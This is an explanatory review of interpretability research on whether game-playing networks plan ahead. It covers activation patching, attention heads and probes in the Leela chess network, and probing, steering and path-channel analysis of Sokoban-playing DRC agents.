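Look-ahead would have helped the network during training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's training games come from a search guided by a Leela network, and that the policy learns to match how often that search visited each move. The network therefore had to reproduce the results of a search it could not run. Training rewarded a good match however the network produced it, so stored patterns would have worked as well as look-ahead wherever they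 gave the same answer.

The network's input for each square includes a fixed code listing the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so part of the geometry of chess is present before any training. The original network took in the last eight positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position, which let them alter a board without inventing a history for it.

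### The knight sacrifice

In the paper's running example, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn on h7. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The capture makes the mate possible because the pawn had been blocking the h-file in front of Black's king on h8. This sequence is the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Counting each side's turn separately, the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's move the third.

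Jenner and colleagues wanted positions like this one, where a player would struggle to choose well without considering later moves. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, or if the full network gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there would be one definite third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

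This filter makes look-ahead easier to find, so the results are weak evidence of how often Leela uses it. Jenner remarks in a post of the same title (2024) that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures the piece there. Most of the effects are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles. The restriction to solved puzzles seems to matter less, since Sandmann and colleagues found similar patterns in puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong.

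### Patching one square at a time

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a second board that differed by one small change, such as an added pawn. They chose changes that ruined the right move in a way only the stronger network registered. Leela's probability for the move had to fall below 10%, while the small network's preference for it barely changed. They then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the damage in log odds:

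log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right move. At 50% the log odds are zero.

In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there would block a rook on h4 from attacking the king, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate. In the early layers, patching h6 does the most damage because the two boards initially differ only on that square. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, the target of a move that White cannot usefully make until Black has replied. In the late layers, it is g6, where the knight lands, because the network scores the knight's move from that square.

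The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the right first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because that square was selected for its large effect, while the third move's target was chosen in advance.

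The effect varies a good deal around the averages. In an interview (Filan 2024, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*), Jenner says that some puzzles show no effect at all, even after the filtering. He could explain many of these individually but did not think his explanations should convince a sceptic.

The input for h4 is the same on both boards, so any difference in the network's activations there must come from information it brought in from elsewhere. As in the Sokoban example, patching does not show what that information is. It could be that the rook will move to h4, that a rook on h4 would give mate, or only that the line from h4 to the king is clear apart from the pawn, which is a fact about the present board.

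### Heads that link the third move to the first

A later move can affect the current choice only if information about that later move reaches the squares from which the network scores its current move. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero and left everything else alone. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, as from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together did much less. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so it is striking that one of them can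 matter this much. (The same interventions also lower the network's estimate of its chance of winning.)

The result depends heavily on sacrifices. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, zeroing L12H12's other 4,095 attention weights does more damage than zeroing that single weight. The head may have another function in these puzzles, or the network may pass on the information some other way.

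A larger group of heads seems to compute what a piece could do after it arrives on a square. Jenner and colleagues searched the network's 360 heads for ones whose weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece, and found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread over all the layers. A rook head mostly links squares in the same row or column, whether or not a rook stands on any of them.

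They hypothesized that the network uses the rook heads to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through heads of the matching piece type, except to the piece's source square (d4 in the example), so that the network could still register the move itself. They ran this test only on puzzles that continue past the third move, where there are further consequences to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square's links in heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square's links in the matching heads.

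This experiment comes closest, among those on Leela, to showing a predicted outcome in the sense used here, because a rook attacks squares from h4 only once it is there. But the heads also carry simpler information. Whether h4 and h8 are on the same file, and what stands between them, are facts about the current board that a rook head would carry in any position. The experiment shows that the network depends on the connections a rook would have from h4, but not whether it combines them into anything like a representation of the later board.

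### Reading the third move with a probe

L12H12 computes its weights by comparing the activations on two squares, and Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same form. Let t₁ and t₃ be the target squares of the first and third moves, and let h_y be the 768 activations on square y after some layer. The probe gives each square y the probability

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y[(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

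U and V are tables of learned weights that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. As in the Sokoban probe, the dot product of the two lists gives each square a score. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The constant c is the same for every square, so it does not affect the probabilities. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, predicts the source square from the target.

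Jenner and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. The probe after layer 12 predicts the third move's target square correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights is correct 15% of the time. Guessing among 64 squares would be correct less than 2% of the time, so even the untrained network contains some useful information, perhaps because it encodes which squares a piece can reach.

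This probe has about 49,000 weights, far more than the 160 in the Sokoban probe, but its form limits its input. When it scores h4, it uses only the activations on h4 and g6. It has no other input showing where the black king is or whether a bishop could block the file. If such facts affect the score, the network must already have encoded them in the activations on one of those two squares.

The more serious doubt concerns t₁, the first move's target square, which the probe receives from Leela's own output. The probe therefore predicts where White will move next given a first move to g6. The random-weights probe gets the same input, so that input alone can't explain the 92%. But a probe that is given the chosen move can't show that the network had computed the third move before it chose the first. The probe's accuracy also peaks after layer 12, when the first move's square already dominates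 the patching results. The patching effect in layer 10 is better evidence that information about the third move enters the computation before the choice.

The labels are ambiguous in a second way. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so the best third move is always the third move Leela would make. The probe may be decoding an intended action or an objective property of the position, and this dataset can't be used to tell which.

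Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be suggestive, but that it would be very unclear what it meant. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play badly, but random changes do similar harm. He had no result in which adding a direction made Leela switch to a move that matched that direction. The case for look-ahead therefore rests on the patching and ablation experiments, which did not use the probe.

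### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on longer lines of play. The player makes the first, third, fifth and seventh moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth turn.

Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the odds of the right first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect. Probe accuracy also falls for later moves, and for the seventh it is only slightly better than with random weights in the network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

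The type of puzzle matters as much as the distance. Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbered in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In any three consecutive moves where the player makes the first and third, the third has the strongest effect when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The effect is moderate when all three squares differ, and weak when the third move lands on the square the opponent just moved to, as in a recapture.

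| Puzzle type | Moves three to five | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Opponent captures, player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | Player lands where the opponent has just moved | Barely any |

The same ordering holds for moves one to three, and roughly for moves five to seven. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate one for each. Attention head L12H12 is fairly consistent with this. In puzzles of type 11223, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, but in puzzles of type 12334 it does not behave as expected.

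L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, has a similar function in longer puzzles and matters more when there is no mate. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. The network probably spreads its computation in those positions over many components, which patching one at a time tends to miss.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studies Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of a chosen strength. Setting a higher strength shifts the influence of the attention heads toward deeper layers, but the shift is no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. This is a little evidence against the idea that longer lines need later layers, as they would if the network worked through the moves one after another. Maia-3 is a different network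 from Leela and the measure is indirect, so the result doesn't settle how Leela handles long lines.

### The opponent's reply

A principal variation contains two kinds of prediction. White's third move is White's own later action, which an agent could represent as an intention. Black's reply is outside White's control. From White's side, the opponent is part of the environment, so the reply is one of the consequences of White's first move.

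| What a researcher might look for | In the example | Kind of fact | Can a probe read it? | Does patching show a role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Knight to g6 | The agent's next action | Yes, by design | Yes, in late layers |
| Second move | Pawn takes knight | An effect of the first move | Yes, in Cruz's tests | No clear direct role |
| Third move | Rook to h4 | The agent's own later action | Yes, 92% for the target square | Yes, 1.88 in layer 10 |
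| Position after the third move | Black is checkmated | A future state of the world | Not tested | Only indirectly, through piece-movement heads |

When the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so predicting that square takes no foresight. Cruz therefore also probed puzzles in which all five moves land on different squares. In these puzzles, the probes predicted the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line, with high accuracy, which mostly peaked at layer 13. The fourth move was harder to decode than the player's fifth, which is odd if the network works through the line in order, because the fifth move responds to the fourth.

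High accuracy for the second move is weaker evidence than it looks. The filter kept only puzzles whose reply even the small network could predict, and the probe on random weights also did notably better on the first and second moves than on later ones. In the knight example, Black has only one legal reply.

In the patching experiments, a separate second or fourth square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations. The replies in their dataset may be too obvious to need much computation. The experiment could also miss a prediction that the network does use, because it measures the fall in the odds of the right move, and removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make that move any worse. For example, if Black doesn't take the knight, moving it is still a good choice for White.

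A more sensitive test would start from a tempting move that fails only because of one strong reply. If the network rejects the move because it represents the reply, patching the reply's square should make the bad move more likely. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran roughly the reverse test on a newer Leela network, BT4. In one position, White's queen can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, because a black knight blocks the black rook that would otherwise defend the pawn. They found a signal that marks the squares the rook defends. When they copied it onto h7, the probability of the queen's move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

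The network's choice thus depends on whether the opponent could take the queen. But whether the rook defends h7 is a fact about the current position. Like the lock on the drawer in the earlier example, it is a precondition of the outcome, and the network may use it without representing the capture that would follow.

According to Jenner's post, Jenner and colleagues first hoped to probe for future board positions, but were unsure what the labels should be. A network might represent the most likely future board, the probabilities of several, or a separate board for each candidate move, and a linear probe trained to find one of these could fail if the network represents another. Moves are easier to label, which is partly why the evidence from chess is mostly about moves rather than the positions they produce.

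### One line or several

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead, which follows the best line, from search, which compares that line with others. The 2024 experiments tested only for look-ahead. A network could follow one promising line and default to some safe move if that line failed. It would then predict the consequences of one candidate action and have no information about the others.

Cruz looked for a second line of moves in Leela, using 609 puzzles selected from about four million on Lichess. In each puzzle, Leela had to give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After either one, it had to give at least 70% to a single reply and then at least 70% to a single third move. The two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in mate. Cruz then altered each board so that both first moves became bad, and patched one square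 at a time as before.

Patching the target square of either line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but hardly at all between the two lines. The network therefore seems to represent both lines at once, with each supporting its own first move.

This does not quite show that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A's more likely, even if the network scores the two lines separately. The network may compare them only in the last step, when it turns scores into probabilities, though that could be enough for choosing a move. The effects were also fairly small, and Cruz charts them for four groups of puzzles that together contain only 267 positions.

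An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan suggests that the network combines different lines to some extent before that last step. In a few positions, two different first moves both led to mate. Interfering with one of them left the network's evaluation of the position high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. An evaluation based on the better of the two lines would behave this way. Jenner's team had no reliable way to find many such positions, so they never turned the test into a proper experiment.

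Lin and colleagues measured how much BT4's computations for its two most likely moves overlap. They divided the network's computation into small units called features, and for each move they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the two lists shared only about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the features on either list. When one move was the clear favourite, the overlap fell to 1.63%. In those positions, removing one move's listed feature from the computation changed later features on the same list by 67.1% on average, and features on the other list by 1.8%.

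Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidates. Some of the separation follows from the design, since the network scores each move from the two squares it starts and ends on, and the overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square. A network could also keep the moves just as far apart without predicting anything, by judging each one on how it looks in the current position. One of Lin and colleagues' case studies does recover the look-ahead that Jenner's team had found, but the overlap figures would also be compatible with a network that doesn't look ahead.

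### Look-ahead or a library of tactics

A reader of Jenner's post objected that the experiments can't distinguish look-ahead from the recognition of patterns that span several moves. In the reader's account of the knight sacrifice, a network might learn that a knight move to g6 is good when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more games it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. This network would also rely on information about h4, so patching that square would do the same damage. Unlike a player who works through the moves, it would fail on exceptions that were missing from its training games.

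Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for any rook mate on an open file, or for any blocked escape, and each of these is closer to a general procedure than the one before. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the attention heads are the best evidence that it goes beyond narrow patterns, because the same heads matter in a wide range of positions. Cruz's finding that one ordering of puzzle types holds at several distances supports this, although Cruz says the results can't establish whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

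A probe can read the third move equally well whether Leela calculated it or learned from experience that this arrangement of pieces ends with a rook on h4. The difference matters most in unfamiliar positions, where experience can mislead. If it does, the two methods would predict different moves, and an overseer would most want a reliable prediction in those positions.

The reader also proposed separating them by training a network both to choose moves and to detect forced mates, but leaving one type of mate out of the second task. A network that looks ahead could still recognise that type by following its own good moves to the end, while one that relies on stored patterns could not. Jenner expected recognition to generalise to a narrow type of mate but was much less sure about a broad one.

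Tests on unusual positions have given mixed results so far. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examined another chess transformer that plays without search. The model followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data and often found sensible moves. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and to Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. It also played much worse than programs that search. Against human opponents on Lichess, though, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess.

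## Can a box-pushing agent's future moves be read before it makes them?

Leela's training games came from a search, so the network had a search to imitate. The Sokoban agents that researchers have studied learned from reward alone, without such an example. Sokoban is also easier to study than chess. It has no opponent, so a researcher can find out what will happen on each square by letting the agent play on.

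### The game and the network

In the version that Bush and colleagues used, every level has four boxes and four targets, and the agent may also stay where it is. When the agent moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case neither moves. Researchers often use the game to study planning, because one bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs into the problem.

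*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC, the type of network that Bush and colleagues later probed. Nothing in its design simulates the game or searches through moves. The network's activations have the same layout as the board, and each layer updates every square from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore spreads about one square per layer, or nine squares in the nine layer updates before each move. Every square also receives a pooled summary of the whole board, which travels faster but carries less detail.

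Guez and colleagues asked whether the trained agent behaved like a planner. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in learned simulator. Its performance fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on.

The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the network kept computing and updating its memory. On medium-difficulty levels, which a smaller network had failed ten times, the extra steps improved performance by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve.

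A planner should benefit from extra time in this way, but the agent might instead have used the time to apply an elaborate rule of thumb. Its behaviour alone could not rule this out.

### Two questions for every square

The effects of a move in Sokoban are local, so Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would be laid out square by square. They trained probes for two concepts, each with the answers up, down, left, right and never:

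- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it next arrive?
- **Box push direction:** the question from the earlier example of a probe, about the next push of a box off this square.

In the earlier example, the strong agent walks round beneath the box and pushes it three squares left along the top edge. Seven squares then have an agent direction, one for each step of the walk and the pushes. The square the box is on and the next two along its route have the box direction "left". Every other square has the answer "never" for both concepts. Agent direction describes only the agent's own path, while box direction is also about the world because it describes what will happen to the boxes.

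Bush and colleagues' agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Each of the network's three layers had its own probes, in the two sizes described earlier (one square or a three-by-three patch), and the baselines on the raw board came in the same sizes. The macro F1 scores were:

| What the probe reads | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, patch | Box direction, one square | Box direction, patch |
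|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A probe that always answered "never" would score just under 0.2. The one-square baseline does little better, because its only input is what currently occupies that square. Comparing patches is fairer, and the activations still score far higher than the board. But a patch leaves out most of the level, so part of the activations' advantage comes from information the network has gathered from further away.

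Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, with one entry for each of the next ten steps. They trained probes to predict each entry from a layer's activations for the whole board. Although these probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the small ones, they did only modestly better than probes given the raw board. The network's plan thus seems to be organized by location more than by time step, so an observer can read where each box will go but can't easily read which box the agent will move first. This may partly explain why Chung and colleagues found that a DRC agent's activations helped only moderately in predicting its exact next five moves.

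In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) independently trained a DRC agent and probed it on much harder levels, which an agent can't solve by taking the nearest reward. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and their probe for the agent's own directions reached 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. These figures leave out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

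### A plan that fails and changes

The probes make a prediction for every square, so Bush and colleagues could draw the decoded plan as arrows on the board. The agent runs through its layers three times before each move, and a new drawing after each run let them watch the plan develop.

In one hand-made level, a box in the upper left has to reach a target near the centre. The shortest route goes down into a narrow corridor and then right, but it can't work because the box would block the corridor and keep the agent from getting to its left side to push it right. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target in the lower left. After the first run through the layers, the decoded arrows follow this route. Over the next few runs, the arrows through the corridor disappear, and a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces them. This all happens within the computation for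 the agent's first two moves.

Bush and colleagues describe the agent as evaluating its first plan and finding it infeasible. The drawings show that the plan changed, but not what caused the change. The level is also one of a handful that the researchers designed and selected to make such changes easy to see.

A larger experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In each of its levels, the agent starts beside a box, with a target on the box's far side. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but makes the level unsolvable, because it blocks the entrance to a dead-end corridor with another box and target at the far end. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 squares to 14. The agent solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridor without extra thinking time, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those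 with the longest.

In the examples with the longest corridor, the agent's decoded path grows backward from the far end, a few squares with each thinking step. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the first box changes, and the agent pushes that box out of the way instead. This timing suggests that the agent avoids blocking the entrance because the network has computed that the agent will need to walk through it. A habit of keeping corridor entrances clear would not obviously take longer to apply to a longer corridor.

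The same improvement appears in ordinary levels. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra runs through the layers.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent often creates such delays for itself. Early in a level it may walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan was worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and it improved faster during the circle. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of the level removed about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it did that in place of many of the circles. These results fit the idea that the agent delays because its plan isn't ready.

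### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes for each copy, since the correct labels depend on how that copy behaves. The probes' scores rose mostly early in training, then improved slightly over the rest of it.

The researchers also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without. This gain rose as the probes got better at decoding the agent's plans. The agent benefited reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well from the last layer.

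Taufeeque and colleagues' longer training run gives some reason to doubt that both measures rose only because the agent was getting better at everything. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. From 100 million steps to two billion, the share of medium levels the agent solved rose from 48% to 77%, while the benefit from thinking time on those levels levelled off and then slowly declined. The benefit from thinking time therefore reflects something other than general skill, although this doesn't prove that the decoded plans cause it.

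Bush and colleagues found readable plans in three networks: a DRC agent with one layer that runs nine times per move, another with nine layers that run once, and a 24-block network with no memory. In the 24-block network, the box probes did best around block 10 and the agent probes around block 16, so the network may compute where the boxes should go before it computes the agent's path.

The result was weaker in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. Bush and colleagues found little sign that the network represented the agent's approach direction. Approach direction within the next 16 steps was easier to decode, but they were unsure what the network was representing. Sokoban may suit this method unusually well because each box follows a route to a fixed place and nothing but the agent moves by itself.

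### Steering the agent

Bush and colleagues' steering experiment tests whether the agent uses these plans. In 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations at every square of the short path. They also added the weights for the direction that would take the agent along the long path to the activations at that path's first square. They counted a success only if the agent took the long path and solved the level.

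In 200 other levels, the agent could push a box along a short or a long route, and the researchers used the weights from the box probe instead.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

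The clearest result is for the box's route at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. At layer 1, the probe's advantage for the box is much smaller. For the agent's path, the random results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can divert the agent from it. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and changed only the start of the long one, steering worked less well, especially for the agent's own path.

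They also tried to make the agent play better. They built 200 levels like the corridor ones, in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of them. In one version, they added the weights for "the agent will step into the corridor here" at the entrance. In another, they added the weights for pushing the first box out of the way. Each version let the agent solve some of these levels, but they worked at different layers. At layer 2, the first was highly successful, while the second did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the second worked much better than the first.

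These levels contain one clear choice each. Taufeeque and colleagues made a tougher test, changing the agent's plan at thousands of ordinary moments in hard levels. Simply adding the probe's weights was too crude there, so they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for the chosen answer to a set level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here h denotes the original activations, p denotes the probe's weights for that answer, and ‖p‖ is the length of p. If the score h·p is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

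With the box probe, the agent's action followed the change in 49.3% of cases on average. In many of the failures, the push would have left a box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues could steer the agent in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5% of cases with this probe. With the probe for the agent's own directions, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

This reverses the order in Bush and colleagues' experiment, where the agent's path was easier to change than the box's route. The levels probably explain the difference. In Bush and colleagues' first set, the only real choice was where to walk, while in an ordinary level the agent mostly walks wherever the next push requires. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which traced the plan to particular groups of activations, reports that the information about the agent's own movement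 affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box.

### Intention or forecast?

The box probe's labels record what later happened on the board, but a box in Sokoban moves only when the agent pushes it. So a box will leave a square to the left exactly when the agent will push it left from that square. The probe might be reading the agent's intention, its forecast of the result, or both, and the probe's F1 score can't show which.

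The full set of arrows contains more than the next push. In the example, two of the three box arrows are on squares that are still empty. These arrows are correct only if the box later reaches those squares, so following the arrows gives the box's route and its final square. But the network need not represent that final square explicitly. Each arrow could be a standing instruction such as "if a box is here, push it left". Someone who knows the rules could work out the route from these instructions, as they could from a list of moves.

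Several of the experiments suggest that the network represents a plan rather than just a forecast of what will happen. Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with no agent on them. Nothing can move on such a board, so the correct forecast is "never" for every square. The decoded arrows still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels they later faded. The network might be making bad forecasts because these boards are very unlike anything in training, but we would expect routes to targets from a planning process that runs whenever there are boxes and targets.

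The probe's mistakes support the same conclusion. According to Bush and colleagues, wrong arrows nearly always disappear later in the episode, and many seem to be routes that the network considered and dropped. The first route through the corridor is an example. It was wrong from the start as a forecast of what the agent would do, but the probe may have correctly read the agent's plan at that moment. An early reading can therefore be accurate about the agent's current plan and still mislead an overseer about what the agent will do.

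Steering also supports the view that the arrows encode a plan, because changing them changed where the agent pushed the boxes. A mere record of where the boxes were expected to go should not have had that effect. But the arrows don't work as simple commands, since Taufeeque and colleagues' agent resisted many pushes that would have left a box stuck. The network may check a push's consequences before making it. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest a less interesting explanation. They changed the plan on only one square, so the activations on the surrounding squares still encoded the old plan and may have overridden the change.

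The corridor experiment is better evidence that consequences matter. The researchers added only the information that the agent would later step into the entrance, which did not specify how to move the box. The agent then stopped pushing the box onto that square. To do this, the network has to relate its later path to where the current push would leave the box. That requires predicting the result of a candidate push at least one step ahead, whether the prediction is stored in the network's activations or only built into its weights.

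Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. The arrows moved to a new route in all five examples where a wall blocked the planned one, but switched to a newly opened shortcut in only three of five. The plan therefore depends on the current board rather than being fixed at the start of the level, but the network doesn't always search for a better route once it has a complete one.

None of these probes tests directly for the outcome of a rejected action. Researchers could take a push that looks promising but makes the level unsolvable, make it in a copy of the game, and label both where the box ends up and which squares the agent can no longer reach. The unreachable squares would be especially informative because finding them requires tracing paths through the level, while the box's new position follows from the push by a simple rule.

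## How does the box-pushing network work out its plan?

The probes and steering experiments show that the DRC network has a plan, but not how it builds one. The weights are a better place to look for the procedure because they determine every step of the computation. In a paper on "path channels", first posted in June 2025 and since revised, Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of the procedure through the weights of a DRC agent trained for two billion steps. The network is small enough to make this practical. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare its 1.28 million parameters with the 124 million of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

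### Reading the plan without a probe

Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96. A channel is a map of the board with one activation for each square. Many channels have a simple meaning. In a "box-right" channel, a strong activation on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. Similar channels represent the agent's own moves, and some channels combine several directions. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan from these maps without training a probe.

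Finding the labels still took work because some channels use negative numbers to mean "yes" and many store their map shifted one or two squares from the board. To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from facts about the present board, with and without the future moves of the agent and boxes. Including future moves raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66 for the box channels and from 0.13 to 0.51 for the agent channels. The channels therefore carry much more than a description of the present, though a good part of their activity remains unexplained.

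Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50, so the plan represents the rough order of moves as well as their locations. For example, a box may have to cross the same square twice, going right the first time and down the second. The long-term "down" channel holds the later push, while the short-term "right" channel keeps it out of the short-term "down" channel. Once the agent has pushed the box right, the short-term "right" channel stops blocking the later push, which then moves into the short-term "down" channel.

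### Damaging and editing the channels

If the plan is in these channels, damaging them should hurt the agent more than damaging others. Taufeeque and colleagues ablated groups of channels and measured the fall in the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels:

| Channels ablated | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 planning channels | 57.6% |
| 37 planning channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

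The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because their groups are the same size. The other channels mostly mark targets, boxes and the agent, or have no clear meaning. The network receives the whole board again at every step, which may be why losing these channels has so little effect.

Ablation doesn't show what a channel means, so the researchers also edited the channels to indicate a different move and checked whether the agent made it. They set the results beside those of the trained probes from their 2024 work:

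| What the researchers edited | Agent's action followed |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, after spreading over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, before spreading | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are expected, because those channels give the output stage the agent's next move. The two probe scores are Taufeeque and colleagues' best-case figures, for steering the agent in any of three directions, and the averages were much lower. Editing the agent channels still works much better than using the agent probe at its best. For boxes, the probe's best-case score comes close to the channels' score, and the margins of error overlap.

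### Building a route

Each layer updates a square from the three-by-three patch around it. This operation is called a convolution, and its small table of weights is a kernel. Let R(x, y) be the activation of a box-right channel on a square, with x increasing to the right. Leaving out a good deal, each layer update does this:

R_new(x, y) = f·R(x − 1, y) + b·R(x + 1, y) + turns + S(x, y)

The weight f extends a path forward. If the agent will push a box right off the square to the left, the box will arrive here and may continue right. The weight b extends a path backward. If a box needs to go right from the next square, one way to get it there is to push it right from this one. "Turns" stands for smaller contributions from the up and down channels. S is a signal from the board, positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. (The real network multiplies several sums like this one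 together inside its memory cells.)

The invented level below has one box (B), one target (T) and the agent (A). Everything outside the drawing is wall. An arrow shows the direction of an active path channel, and ↘ marks a square where "right" and "down" are both active.

```
     Level       Start       Extend      Prune       Settle
     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4
a    A . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
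b    . B . .     . ↘ . .     . ↘ → ↓     . ↘ → ↓     . → → ↓
c    # . # .     # . # ↓     # ↓ # ↓     # × # ↓     # . # ↓
d    # # # T     # # # T     # # # T     # # # T     # # # T
```

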